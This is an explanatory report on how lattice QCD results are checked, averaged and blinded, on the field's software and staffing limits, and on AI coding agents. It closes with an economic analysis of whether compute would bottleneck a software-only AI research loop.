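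*Towards fully bayesian analyses in Lattice QCD* (2023) objects that AIC weights use only the best fit of each formula, whereas a fully Bayesian average would consider the whole range of possible parameter values. The AIC also assumes that the formulas are close to the true one, and the same paper proposes another criterion that depends much less on this assumption. Averaging over data cuts further requires that the points removed are not correlated with the points kept, but points from the same ensemble usually are.

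*Improved information criteria for Bayesian model averaging in lattice field theory* (2022) tested several criteria on artificial data with a known answer of 1.80, using between 160 and 5,120 samples. The averages were consistent with the true value. But the data came from a quadratic formula, and a quadratic was among the formulas being fitted. In a real extrapolation nobody knows the correct formula, and it may not be among those tried.

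The average also depends on what else is on the list. If the group in the invented example added a second curve almost identical to the first, the average would move from 713.0 to 714.4 without any new information. So the quoted error covers only the choices the group thought of, weighted by how many versions of each it listed.

### Hiding the answer

Blinding prevents physicists from steering these choices towards a number they expect. In their 2023 calculation, Blum and colleagues replaced the true correlation function C₀(t) with

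C_b(t) = (b₀ + b₁a² + b₂a⁴) C₀(t)

where the b's are random numbers. b₀ was typically within 20 per cent of one. On the coarsest grid, the second term could be as large as 5 per cent and the third 0.25 per cent. Three numbers were necessary because the collaboration had already shared data from the two coarser grids. With a single hidden factor, anyone could have found it by dividing the new data by the old. At zero spacing only b₀ remains, so the hidden terms disguise both the final answer and the slope of the extrapolation.

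Five teams with no members in common each received data blinded with different random numbers and analysed it independently. They made quite different choices. One team corrected each point for the size of the box, then extrapolated along the paths with the smallest higher-order grid errors. Another fitted all the ensembles at once with one formula that included the box size, the quark masses and the grid spacing. Pairs of teams then compared and criticised their methods, a step called relative unblinding. The collaboration agreed on one procedure and froze it before removing the blinding. The result, 235.6 ± 0.8, was 3.8 standard deviations above a value from collision data.

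In the 2024 calculation, a script generated each team's blinding factor from the team's name, and nobody saw the factors. Four teams did full analyses, and a fifth checked quantities that the factor could not affect, such as energy levels. The collaboration removed the last factor in a joint meeting on 19 July 2024. Blum and colleagues state that they published the same numbers they presented at that year's lattice conference, so they did not adjust the result after seeing it.

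Other groups hide different parts of the calculation. Stokes and colleagues report that BMW and DMZ multiplied all their HVP data by unknown random numbers, which they removed only when the manuscript was almost complete. *The hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 at long distances* (2024), from the Mainz group, modifies the weight K(t) instead of the data. In *Hadronic vacuum polarization for the muon g-2 from lattice QCD* (2024), a hidden number between 0.8 and 1.2 multiplies a normalisation factor that enters squared, so the blinded result could be anywhere from 0.64 to 1.44 times the true one. The HVP dispute was over a difference of about 3 per cent, so nobody could tell from the blinded result which side it favoured.

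Old data were a problem here too. *Light-quark connected intermediate-window contributions to the muon g-2 hadronic vacuum polarization* (2023) adds a random offset of up to one standard deviation to the results from one ensemble, in addition to the usual factor. The 2024 analysis also used an offset where it included older data. It needed another for the effect of unequal quark masses, because it expresses that effect as a ratio, in which a common factor would have cancelled.

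*The hadronic-vacuum-polarization contribution to the muon anomalous magnetic moment* (2026), a calculation with twisted-mass quarks, uses a more elaborate method of blinding. The person responsible for it added the decaying exponentials of fictitious particle states to the correlation function and did not tell the three analysis teams how many. The fictitious energies lie above the lowest real one, so the teams could not identify them from the shape of the curve or by comparing it with their earlier data. For a first comparison, all three teams analysed the same blinded data, so they could check whether they agreed without learning the true value.

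Blinding protects only the analysis. All the teams in a collaboration work from the same configurations and usually the same measurement code, so a mistake made before the data reach them affects every team. A blinded quenched calculation would still have produced a nucleon about 7 per cent too light. And if every team knows only one way to correct for the size of the box, blinding will not reveal an error in that correction.

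### FLAG's thresholds

Checks between collaborations need common standards. The Flavour Lattice Averaging Group (FLAG), which physicists set up in 2007, grades published results and averages those that pass. It covers quark masses, decay rates and many other quantities, but not HVP. *FLAG Review 2024* (Aoki, Blum and colleagues, 2024), the sixth edition, describes the grading. For each of the main extrapolations, a calculation receives a green star for satisfactory control of the error, a green circle for a reasonable attempt at it, and otherwise a red square.

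| Extrapolation | Green star | Green circle |
|---|---|---|
| Quark mass | Lightest pion below 200 MeV, with three or more masses; or two masses, one within 10 MeV of 135 MeV and the other below 200 MeV | Lightest pion 200–400 MeV, with three or more masses; or two masses, the lightest below 200 MeV; or one within 10 MeV of 135 MeV |
| Lattice spacing | Three or more spacings, two below 0.1 fm, with (largest/smallest)² at least 2 | Two or more spacings, one below 0.1 fm, with (largest/smallest)² at least 1.4 |
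| Volume | (m_π/200 MeV)² exp(4 − m_πL) below 1, or three or more volumes | The same with 3 in place of 4, or two or more volumes |

In the volume rule, m_π is the lightest pion mass and L is the size of the largest box used at that mass. At the real pion mass, a star requires a box about 4.7 fm wide, and a circle requires one about 3.2 fm wide. The RBC/UKQCD simulations of 2024 would earn three stars. Their lattice spacings are 0.114, 0.084 and 0.073 fm, and the squared ratio of the largest to the smallest is 2.4. Their lightest pion mass is 131 MeV, in a box with m_πL of 4.7. A two-nucleon calculation at a pion mass of 714 MeV would get a red square for quark mass, however good its statistics.

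One red square excludes a result from the average. A result must also have a complete error budget and be either published in a peer-reviewed journal or a simple update of published work. FLAG leaves out quenched results, except in studies of the strong coupling, because the error from quenching is uncontrolled. It averages calculations with three and four types of sea quark separately. FLAG members generally do not review their own papers, and the members of each working group must come from different collaborations.

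Aoki and colleagues describe the criteria as subjective and evolving. In 2010, for example, FLAG gave a red square to every result that relied on the lowest-order perturbative correction for a certain conversion factor. By 2013 it had decided this was too strict. Since 2016 the symbols have rated only the simulation's parameters. The working groups judge the quality of the analysis separately. Where they think an average would understate the uncertainty, they give a more cautious estimate instead.

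The latest edition also reports how far each calculation had to extrapolate:

δ = |Q(a_min) − Q(0)| / σ

Here Q(a_min) is the result on the finest grid, Q(0) is the result at zero spacing, and σ is the error on Q(0). If δ exceeds 3, a working group may multiply the error by 1 + 2(δ − 3)/3 before averaging. A calculation whose finest-grid result lies 6σ from its zero-spacing result would then enter the average with three times its stated error. FLAG does not yet exclude results because of a large δ.

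### A small average

FLAG weights each result by one over the square of its total error. The following example uses three invented results. Results A and B come from the same configurations, so their statistical errors are correlated.

| Result | Value | Statistical error | Systematic error | Total error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.47 |
| B | 103.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.26 |
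| C | 106.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.26 |

The weighted average is 102.4. If the three results were independent, its error would be 1.0. When FLAG has reason to think two errors are related, it assumes they are completely correlated. For the statistical errors of A and B, this adds twice the product of their weights and errors, 2 × 0.47 × 0.26 × 1.2 × 1.6, to the square of the average's error, which raises that error to 1.2.

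The three results also differ by more than their errors would explain. The sum of the squared deviations from the average, each divided by its squared error, is χ² = 5.9. With three results and one fitted average, it should be about 2. FLAG then multiplies all the errors by the square root of 5.9/2, or 1.7, so the final answer is 102.4 ± 2.1, with an error twice as large as in the simplest calculation.

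The central value does not change, because the weights ignore the correlation. A and B together still get nearly three-quarters of the weight, although they share the same samples. Stretching widens all the errors equally and does not show which result is wrong. It also does nothing if all three results agree because they share a mistake.

### What agreement is worth

Aoki and colleagues write that agreement between different ways of putting quarks on the grid adds significantly to their confidence, but that nobody can quantify this confidence and the quoted errors do not reflect it. Two averages with the same error bar may therefore deserve different amounts of trust if one comes from a single calculation and the other from five.

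Averaging reduces the error more when the calculations are more independent. The average of eight independent results with equal errors has 35 per cent of the error of a single result. If half of each squared error comes from a shared source, this rises to 75 per cent, and even an unlimited number of results could not reduce it below 71 per cent.

Counting papers can overstate the number of independent checks. Boccaletti and colleagues compare their value for the main part of the HVP window with seven lattice results from outside BMW. One of these is by Christoph Lehner and Aaron Meyer, who also co-authored the RBC/UKQCD result on the list, so the agreement comes from fewer than seven separate outside teams.

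Groups with different configurations may also share methods. RBC/UKQCD uses a formula by Maxwell Hansen and Agostino Patella to correct its 2024 result for the size of the box, and BMW uses work by the same two theorists as a check. An error in the formula could affect both. Simulating a large box directly, as BMW did at 11 fm, reduces this risk. Blum and colleagues compared pairs of ensembles that differed only in volume and found that the corrected results agreed.

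Calculations can pass FLAG's thresholds and still conflict. Physicists need a number called B₅ to predict how undiscovered particles would affect the conversion of kaons into their antiparticles. Three calculations with three types of sea quark average 0.691 ± 0.014. The only accepted calculation with four types gives 0.49 ± 0.04, about 4.5 standard deviations lower. Results conflict less sharply on how much the masses of the up and down quarks contribute to the nucleon's mass. Five calculations with three types of sea quark average 42.2 ± 2.4 MeV, while two with four types average 60.9 ± 6.5 MeV.

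The fourth type is the charm quark, and Aoki and colleagues expect its presence in the sea to make little difference to most quantities. The error on at least one of the two B₅ values is therefore probably underestimated, even though every calculation behind them met the criteria. The conflict is easy to see because FLAG lists the two values separately. Combining them and stretching the error in the usual way would have given about 0.67 ± 0.06, which has a wide error but doesn't show that the calculations disagree.

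## People, software and collaborations as limits

Checking a lattice result takes people as well as computers. When five teams in the RBC and UKQCD collaborations separately analysed the same hadronic vacuum polarization (HVP) data, the extra effort was mostly physicists' time. A machine ten times faster would not deliver lattice QCD results ten times sooner, because it would shorten only the time people spend waiting for computations to finish.

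For twenty years, Gottlieb underestimated the work that Monte Carlo calculations required. When he started his first one as a postdoc at Fermilab, he was used to calculations on paper, which took a few months at most. In 2001 he was back at Fermilab on sabbatical, still doing similar Monte Carlo calculations. His remark about misjudging "the time and effort" does not separate slow computers from slow human work, and both contributed. But the formula he presented in Berlin that year includes only operations, solver iterations and the trajectories between independent samples, not the work of writing the program, testing it or analysing the output.

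### From an idea to a running program

In *LQCDMASTER*, Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe how a physicist usually computes a quantity in lattice QCD. The physicist defines the quantity, works out how to compute it, writes the code, debugs it on a few test configurations, moves it to a large GPU machine and analyses the results. They estimate that an expert needs hours to days to implement one quantity, with three to five rounds of debugging.

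One step that easily goes wrong is working out the contractions. To calculate a correlation function, the program has to connect every quark created at the start to a quark of the same type removed at the end. It does this in every possible way and adds up the results. For a particle with n_u up quarks, n_d down quarks and n_s strange quarks, the number of ways is

n_u! × n_d! × n_s!

A proton has two up quarks and one down quark, which gives 2 terms. A deuteron has three of each, which gives 36. A triton, the nucleus with one proton and two neutrons, has four up and five down quarks, which gives 24 × 120 = 2,880. Exchanging two identical quarks changes the sign of a term. A program with one wrong sign or index can run normally and calculate the wrong quantity.

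### Moving the code to new machines

Physicists also have to adapt their programs to each new type of computer. Four large American machines, Summit, Perlmutter, Frontier and Aurora, use three programming systems between them: CUDA for Nvidia chips, HIP for AMD and SYCL for Intel. The best way to arrange data in memory differs between CPUs and GPUs too. Boyle and colleagues estimate that moving to a new architecture has a lead time of several years, so the work has to begin long before a centre installs the machine.

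Preparing software early also helps physicists get machine time. According to *Project X* (2013), American lattice groups were often able to use new supercomputers while the centres were still testing them, because their software was ready.

The largest lattice codes have up to 200,000 lines, and scientific code typically stays in use for at least ten years. Most theory groups can't maintain code that large for that long. In *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community*, Fleming, Hackett and colleagues (2026) describe even a well-funded group as one professor, one postdoc and several students. They explain that American lattice physicists formed the USQCD collaboration because hardware and software were changing too fast for single groups to keep up.

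USQCD has 180 members, more than 90 per cent of the lattice QCD researchers in American nuclear and particle physics, according to the *White Paper on Software Infrastructure for Advanced Nuclear Physics Computing* (2025). It develops software, trains students and postdocs, and allocates time on medium-sized computers at three national laboratories. *Lattice QCD and Particle Physics* (2022) counted about 100 of the then 170 members as working on numerical projects at any given time. A large particle experiment has around a thousand members, several times as many as the whole American lattice community.

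Shared software reduces the work each group has to repeat. Edwards and Joó's *The Chroma Software System for Lattice QCD* describes a project that Jefferson Lab began for American groups and UKQCD later joined. Chroma's layered design lets it run on anything from a desktop workstation to the QCDOC supercomputer. Grid, a newer C++ library, and QUDA, a library of GPU routines, now work with all three GPU makers' systems.

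The field still maintains several large codes. *Lattice QCD Application Development within the US DOE Exascale Computing Project* (2017) cites QUDA, Chroma, Grid, the MILC code and CPS, the software of the RBC and UKQCD collaborations. Maintaining them separately duplicates some effort, but it makes comparisons between collaborations more useful, because a bug in one code is unlikely to appear in another.

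### Sharing configurations

Groups share configurations as well as programs. *Continuing Progress on a Lattice QCD Software Infrastructure* (2008) lists an archive at Brookhaven, another called the Gauge Connection, and the International Lattice Data Grid, which links collections in several countries.

A group that downloads an existing ensemble can start measuring at once, which can save a great deal of computing. Boyle and colleagues estimate that generating an ensemble with 96³ × 192 points and domain-wall quarks, which nearly preserve chiral symmetry, takes 120 hours at a sustained exaflops. It would take 7,500 hours, or about ten months, at the 16 petaflops that lattice code has sustained on part of Frontier.

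### Paying for people between physics and computing

Much of the money for American lattice software has come from special programmes. SciDAC, a Department of Energy programme for scientific computing, had funded three lattice software projects by 2013. The *Report of the Snowmass 2013 Computing Frontier working group on Lattice Field* (2013) warned that grants to theory groups could not by themselves support the people who write the code. The department's Exascale Computing Project later paid for some of this work, including staff, postdocs and students.

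Boyle and colleagues made much the same complaint nine years later, writing that the large codes still had no secure arrangement for development and support. They thought theoretical particle physics had been among the last areas of physics to recognise the importance of computing, which made it harder for people skilled in both to get university posts. They asked for permanent software positions at the national laboratories and for five-year tenure-track posts shared between laboratories and universities. They also worried that large technology companies and start-ups would attract many of the best people.

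Both documents are appeals for funding, so they may overstate the shortage, and neither measures how many results it delayed. But the codes clearly need years of specialised work, and short grants are a poor way to keep the people who do it.

### Why known methods waited

People also develop the faster algorithms. Boyle and colleagues estimate that over almost forty years, better algorithms improved simulations each year by about as much as faster chips did. If so, simulation performance would have doubled only about half as many times on the same computers without them.

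More programmers would not necessarily have brought every algorithm into use sooner. Multigrid solvers made calculations with Wilson quarks about ten times faster, but the American particle physics programme relies mainly on staggered and domain-wall quarks. Similar gains for those types were still a research question in 2022 because of unsolved mathematical problems.

Programming caused other delays, such as the wait for GPU code to find the eigenvectors in Clark, Hanlon and colleagues' two-nucleon calculations.

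Many newer ideas have been tested only on toy models. *Towards Precision-Controlled Partonic Structures from First Principles* (He, 2026) combines neural networks with hybrid Monte Carlo and gets far less correlation between successive samples. The tests used a two-dimensional theory much simpler than QCD, so they don't show on their own whether the gain will hold in four dimensions.

### An agent that writes lattice code

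AI agents can now automate some of the programming. These are language models connected to tools that let them write files, run programs and respond to the output. Gao and colleagues' system, LQCDMaster, turns a request in ordinary English into a program for PyQUDA, a Python interface to QUDA.

The system works in two stages. A planning agent first proposes the quantities, quark propagators and settings, and a second agent criticises the plan until it passes. A physicist can then review the plan before a third agent writes and tests the code. Experts supplied written guidance for each stage. The language model gets the contractions from a conventional program, which lists every pairing of quarks and works out the signs, rather than writing them itself.

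Gao and colleagues compared LQCDMaster with code written by experts on 70 tasks, using the language model GPT-5.4 and an ensemble of 24³ × 72 points. An exact match means agreement to about one part in 10¹². In the table, two-point functions are the kind of correlation function that gives hadron masses. Three-point functions add a probe between the hadron's creation and removal.

| Type of task | Tasks | Exact match | Wrong sign or phase only | Other failure | Expert's time | LQCDMaster's time |
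|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson loops (gluons only) | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 hour | 3.5 min |
| Two-point, quarks at one site | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 2 hours | 4.0 min |
| Two-point, quarks apart | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 4 hours | 4.5 min |
| Three-point, mesons | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 4 hours | 6.2 min |
| Three-point, baryons | 15 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 8 hours | 10.9 min |

Of the 70 programs, 63 matched exactly, and the code was ready 17 to 54 times sooner. The speed-ups are rough, because Gao and colleagues do not explain how they measured the experts' hours.

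All four failed programs passed the automatic checks and ran without errors, but their results were wrong, and only a comparison with an expert's code exposed this. They were all in the category where an agent would save an expert the most time. For a new quantity there is no expert code to compare with, and Gao and colleagues conclude that such work still needs human review.

Most of the success seems to depend on the expert guidance and the contraction tool. With a different language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the same system matched 56 of the 70 tasks. Claude Code, a general programming agent, had the PyQUDA documentation but neither the guidance nor the contraction tool. It produced no working program for any of the 20 simple two-point tasks.

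### Agents for analysis and algebra

In *Automated Extraction of Collins-Soper Kernel from Lattice QCD using An Autonomous AI*, Tan, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave an agent called PhysMaster the whole task of extracting the Collins-Soper kernel. The kernel describes how the sideways motion of quarks inside a hadron appears to change with energy, and extracting it takes a long chain of fits, corrections and extrapolations.

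PhysMaster explores different ways of doing this as branches of a tree. A "supervisor" agent scores each attempt, and the program picks the next branch by the largest value of

Q/N + C √(ln N_parent / N)

where Q is the branch's total score, N is the number of times the program has tried it, N_parent is the same count for the branch it grew from, and C is an adjustable constant. The first term favours branches that have done well, and the second favours those the program has rarely tried.

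Tan and colleagues call PhysMaster an autonomous AI physicist and say that it cut the work from months to hours, but they publish no timings. PhysMaster started from existing correlation functions and generated no lattice data. Its result agreed with earlier lattice work, but this is weaker evidence than agreement in a blind analysis would be, because PhysMaster's library included results from the calculation that had supplied its data. The signal at large distances also became steadier partly because the analysis assumed a particular formula there, which adds no new information.

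In *LaMET-Agent* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the language model has a narrower job. It recommends settings, such as which time separations to fit, and conventional programs do all the arithmetic. The system repeated four published analyses of how quarks share momentum inside pions and kaons, and its results were consistent with the originals. In the kaon analysis, however, eight of the nine initial fits missed the quality threshold. The program recorded the failures and continued with the best fits available, so the final agreement is little evidence of the quality of those fits. The group has not yet compared the agent with human experts.

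The same paper argues that agents in this field are limited more by lack of access to working knowledge than by reasoning ability. Much of that knowledge is in collaborations' private code or is only briefly summarized in publications. Claude Code's failure on the simplest LQCDMaster tasks fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, people will have to write down what they know before agents can take over much of their work.

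The algebra around a lattice calculation may be easier to automate. Predictions for some decays combine a lattice result with one from perturbation theory, and the two use different conventions. Lundstrum (2026), in *Agentic AI for QCD perturbation theory*, used Claude models to calculate conversion factors for three sets of processes, splitting each calculation into small pieces of code that could be tested separately.

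The theory also provides checks on the whole answer. For example, certain infinite terms must not depend on an arbitrary quantity called the gauge parameter. In the first calculation, each of four such checks exposed a mistake. All the mistakes came from assumptions that Claude had made where the instructions were not strict enough, such as treating the same mathematical object differently in different steps. After the corrections, the result agreed at the first comparison with one that a collaborator had obtained without Claude. For the third calculation, Lundstrum gave a new agent the instructions and code from the first. This calculation took only a few hours, including the checks.

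Lundstrum's errors were easier to find than those in the four baryon programs because perturbation theory provided tests that did not require comparison with another person's answer. Agents save the most time where such tests exist.

Nobody has yet reported an agent running the main simulations. *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026) proposes one that would monitor the acceptance rate, autocorrelation and topological charge.

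### Eight hours in a 500-hour project

How much time faster coding saves depends on the rest of the project. If coding takes a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times faster, the project takes

1 − f + f/s

of its original time. As a hypothetical example, suppose a project takes 500 hours and writing the code takes 8 of them. Then f is 0.016. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would still take 492 hours, a saving of 1.6 per cent. LQCDMaster's 44-fold speed-up on baryon tasks would already achieve nearly all of that.

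Gao and colleagues accept that their agent does not change the compute needed for production, which still depends on the solver, the size of the ensemble and the number of configurations. But the example counts only coding time. An agent could save more human time on a project that also needs a long port or months of analysis.

The stronger case for agents is that they could change which calculations physicists attempt. Gao and colleagues argue that the effort of coding causes an "exploration bias", in which physicists keep computing standard quantities because unusual ones take too long to program. In a second hypothetical example, each new idea takes 8 hours to code and 2 hours to test on existing configurations. A physicist working on one idea at a time could try ten in 100 hours. If coding took 11 minutes, they could try about 46. The tests would then use 92 hours of machine time instead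 of 20, so faster coding would increase the demand for computing.

Some early evidence supports this argument. Physicists usually measure how the quarks in a meson share its momentum by separating them along one axis of the grid. Gao and colleagues used the agent LQCDMaster to separate them diagonally, which they believe nobody had done before. They also calculated masses for the deuteron, the triton and several particles containing strange quarks. They chose all of these quantities themselves, and the agent made the calculations quick to program, but it did not reduce the noise that makes nuclei hard to simulate.

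The group checked the diagonal calculation against a separately written program, and the two agreed within statistical errors. If an expert has to write such a program by hand for every new type of quantity, the agent saves little time on the first calculation. It saves more later, when physicists want many variations of a calculation they have already checked.

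## What the record suggests for AI research done entirely in software

When an AI agent cuts a physicist's coding time from hours to minutes, the physicist spends more of the day waiting for tests to run. AI companies could meet the same limit on a much larger scale. AI research consists largely of writing programs and running experiments on computers, so AI systems that could do this work would greatly increase the supply of research labour. They could look for better training methods, use these to build more capable systems, and set those systems to work on the next improvements. In a software-only research loop, all of this happens on a fixed stock of computing hardware. Researchers disagree about whether progress would then accelerate or stall for lack of computing power to test new ideas.

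### How far labour can replace compute

The answer depends partly on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily one input to research can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research compute K and labour L into a single quantity, research effort:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight given to compute. Economists call this formula a constant-elasticity production function because σ stays the same however much of each input researchers use. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ).

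Suppose the two inputs have equal weights and both start at 1, and labour then rises 1,000-fold while compute stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and effort rises to 1/(½ + 1/2000), or about 2. If σ is 2, ρ is ½ and effort rises to (½ + ½√1000)², or about 270.

| Elasticity σ | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
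| 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 270 | no limit |

Below 1, labour and compute are complements, and effort has a ceiling that no amount of labour can raise. Above 1 they are substitutes.

Whether the loop accelerates also depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Whitfill and Wu assume that the quality of algorithms, A, improves at a rate proportional to A^φ F^λ. The exponent φ is below 1 if each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last, and λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time get in one another's way. Once AI systems do the research, better algorithms let the same chips run more of them, so labour grows with A. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates without limit when φ + λ exceeds 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If σ is below 1, effort reaches its ceiling, so φ alone has to exceed 1. If φ did exceed 1, a constant number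 of human researchers could also produce an explosion, which they find fairly implausible.

### The case that compute binds late

A blog post from Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, pointed out that σ is about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With that value and equal weights, progress could never exceed about five times its present pace. Tom Davidson replied in a research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He thinks a ceiling below ten times today's pace is implausible, because unlimited researchers would have options that a washing-machine factory mostly lacks. They could design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the software.

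Davidson also doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply here. They typically rely on data where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas the loop would change it by several powers of ten. They also account for more workers but not smarter ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as their company's best rather than its median.

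Davidson also argues that researchers need experiments rather than compute as such, and that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. A sceptic could reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and that fixed hardware allows only a fixed number of those. Davidson answers that algorithmic progress has not slowed over the past ten years, even though the number of such experiments the world could run fell because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips.

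Davidson concludes that σ probably lies between 0.83 and 1, so compute would hardly limit progress early on but could limit it a great deal later. The formula supports this only roughly. With 1,000 times the labour, effort at 0.83 is already only a third of what it is at 1, and with 100,000 times the labour it is a sixteenth. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute in less than a year. He bases his range for σ on judgements about what a very large number of researchers could do, and nobody has measured σ.

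### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek divided their resources between compute and employees from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If the companies responded by using far more compute per employee, the two inputs are substitutes. The estimate was 2.58, which means that a tenfold fall in the relative price of compute goes with a 380-fold rise in compute per employee.

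They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which is research compute divided by the compute used in a full training run. Each such experiment needs more compute as models grow. The estimate fell to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour would be useless without more experiments.

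Both estimates rest on 27 observations and a good deal of guesswork. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every company and year. This assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant throughout the data, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also fragile, dropping to 0.89, about one standard error below 1, when compute prices are calculated differently. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, although it crosses the dividing line at 1.

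A later paper they both co-wrote, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), calls their findings inconclusive. It also cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the one-third ratio. The estimates of σ would be affected if the ratio changed over time, but not if it were only wrong by a constant factor.

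### Innovations that pay off only at scale

Compute could also limit progress through the training runs themselves. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) set out to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Together, the innovations they tested made training 7.9 times more efficient, although multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7.

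They then compared an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, on which current language models are based. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy performance target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training compute of a typical notable model of 2023, they attributed 88 per cent of the gains they could reconstruct, counted in doublings, to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The benefit of both changes depends on scale.

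Anson Ho discusses what this means for the loop in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). If most of the gain came from using a few innovations at larger and larger scale, earlier models of the loop credited researchers with gains that came from bigger training runs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, bases its main estimate of algorithmic progress on the assumption that an innovation saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. The gains that depend on scale would stop growing if hardware were fixed.

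Ho is cautious about the evidence because the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, while the conclusions concern models trained with about 10²³. Better training data may also explain much of the progress, and it is less clear that gains from data need larger runs. He leans against an explosion but puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15 per cent. That is within Davidson's range for much the same event, so the two disagree less about the odds than one would expect from their arguments.

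Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute each year. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university groups already do to some extent.

### Is the loop accelerating now?

AI systems can speed up AI research without causing self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities and ask whether the product exceeds 1:

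return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms

They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and estimate the third quantity at 6.5 on that scale. Acceleration then requires research effort to rise by 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, for each additional point on the index.

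The available evidence suggests a smaller response. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from early 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. In a more recent survey, Anthropic engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gain, but expect the response to grow as models improve, so they do not rule out acceleration in the near future.

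The comparison between 9 and 15 per cent is sensitive to the other inputs. Ho's best guess is that AI software becomes ten times more efficient each year, with a range of 2 to 50. Assuming a tenfold yearly gain instead of a threefold one doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below 9. But OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the return is lower and the threshold is higher.

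METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a more direct measurement in July (METR 2026). It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. From interviews with two contributors, METR estimated that each 1 per cent improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour. It then let AI agents work on the same program and looked for the budget at which people would have achieved the same improvement. This "expenditure horizon", above which people were the better investment, was between zero and $3,000, or an improvement of about 1 per cent at most.

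The agents seem to have run out of good ideas before they ran out of compute. They had continuous access to four nodes of H100 chips, and although experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, METR doubts that cheaper experiments would have increased the best improvement the agents found. The bottleneck could change quickly, since the older models GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real improvement while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did.

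A newer theoretical paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), models how automation spreads across research tasks but leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training.

### What algorithms achieved on the same machines

Lattice QCD has a longer record of software progress than modern AI, and part of it supports the case for acceleration. Between 2001 and 2008, better algorithms cut the number of operations needed for a simulation by a factor of about 1.5 a year for quarks of 20 MeV and an estimated 1.9 to 2.5 a year at the physical mass, near the bottom of Ho's range for AI software. These gains took effect without new hardware.

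Finding the methods did not always take much computing either. Hasenbusch's toy model correctly predicted the first gain from mass preconditioning in full QCD. This is the kind of extrapolation from small experiments that Davidson has in mind.

Some advances were also limited by human research effort rather than computing power. Multiple time-scale integration, proposed in 1992, became fully useful only with Hasenbusch's 2001 method for splitting the determinant. A much larger research workforce might have made the connection years earlier. More researchers could also help with the mathematical problems that still held up some multigrid solvers in 2022.

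But better algorithms alone would not have made realistic simulations feasible. Even with the algorithms of 2008, a lattice machine of 2000 would have needed decades to produce a single ensemble at the physical point. The gains were also smallest for heavy quarks, the only ones a small machine could handle. A group restricted to heavy quarks would have gained only a factor of two and had less reason to look for better methods. Similarly, the Transformer's advantage grows at harder targets.

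Hardware also improved throughout. According to *Lattice QCD and the Balkan physicists contribution* (2015), Creutz's first calculation with three colours needed a speed of about 1 megaflops, and the machine behind the full hadron spectrum of 2008 ran at about 100 teraflops, a 100-million-fold increase. The paper credits Moore's law with making the spectrum possible, which overlooks the algorithms that the calculation also needed. *General Physics Motivations for Numerical Simulations of Quantum Field Theory* says that progress required better theory, better ways of putting quarks on the grid, better algorithms and faster machines, all together. It adds that larger simulations prompted physicists to develop new algorithms. Some of the progress in software may therefore have depended on hardware growth, though nobody knows what physicists would have invented if their computers had stopped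 improving in 1985.

### Steps that have to wait for one another

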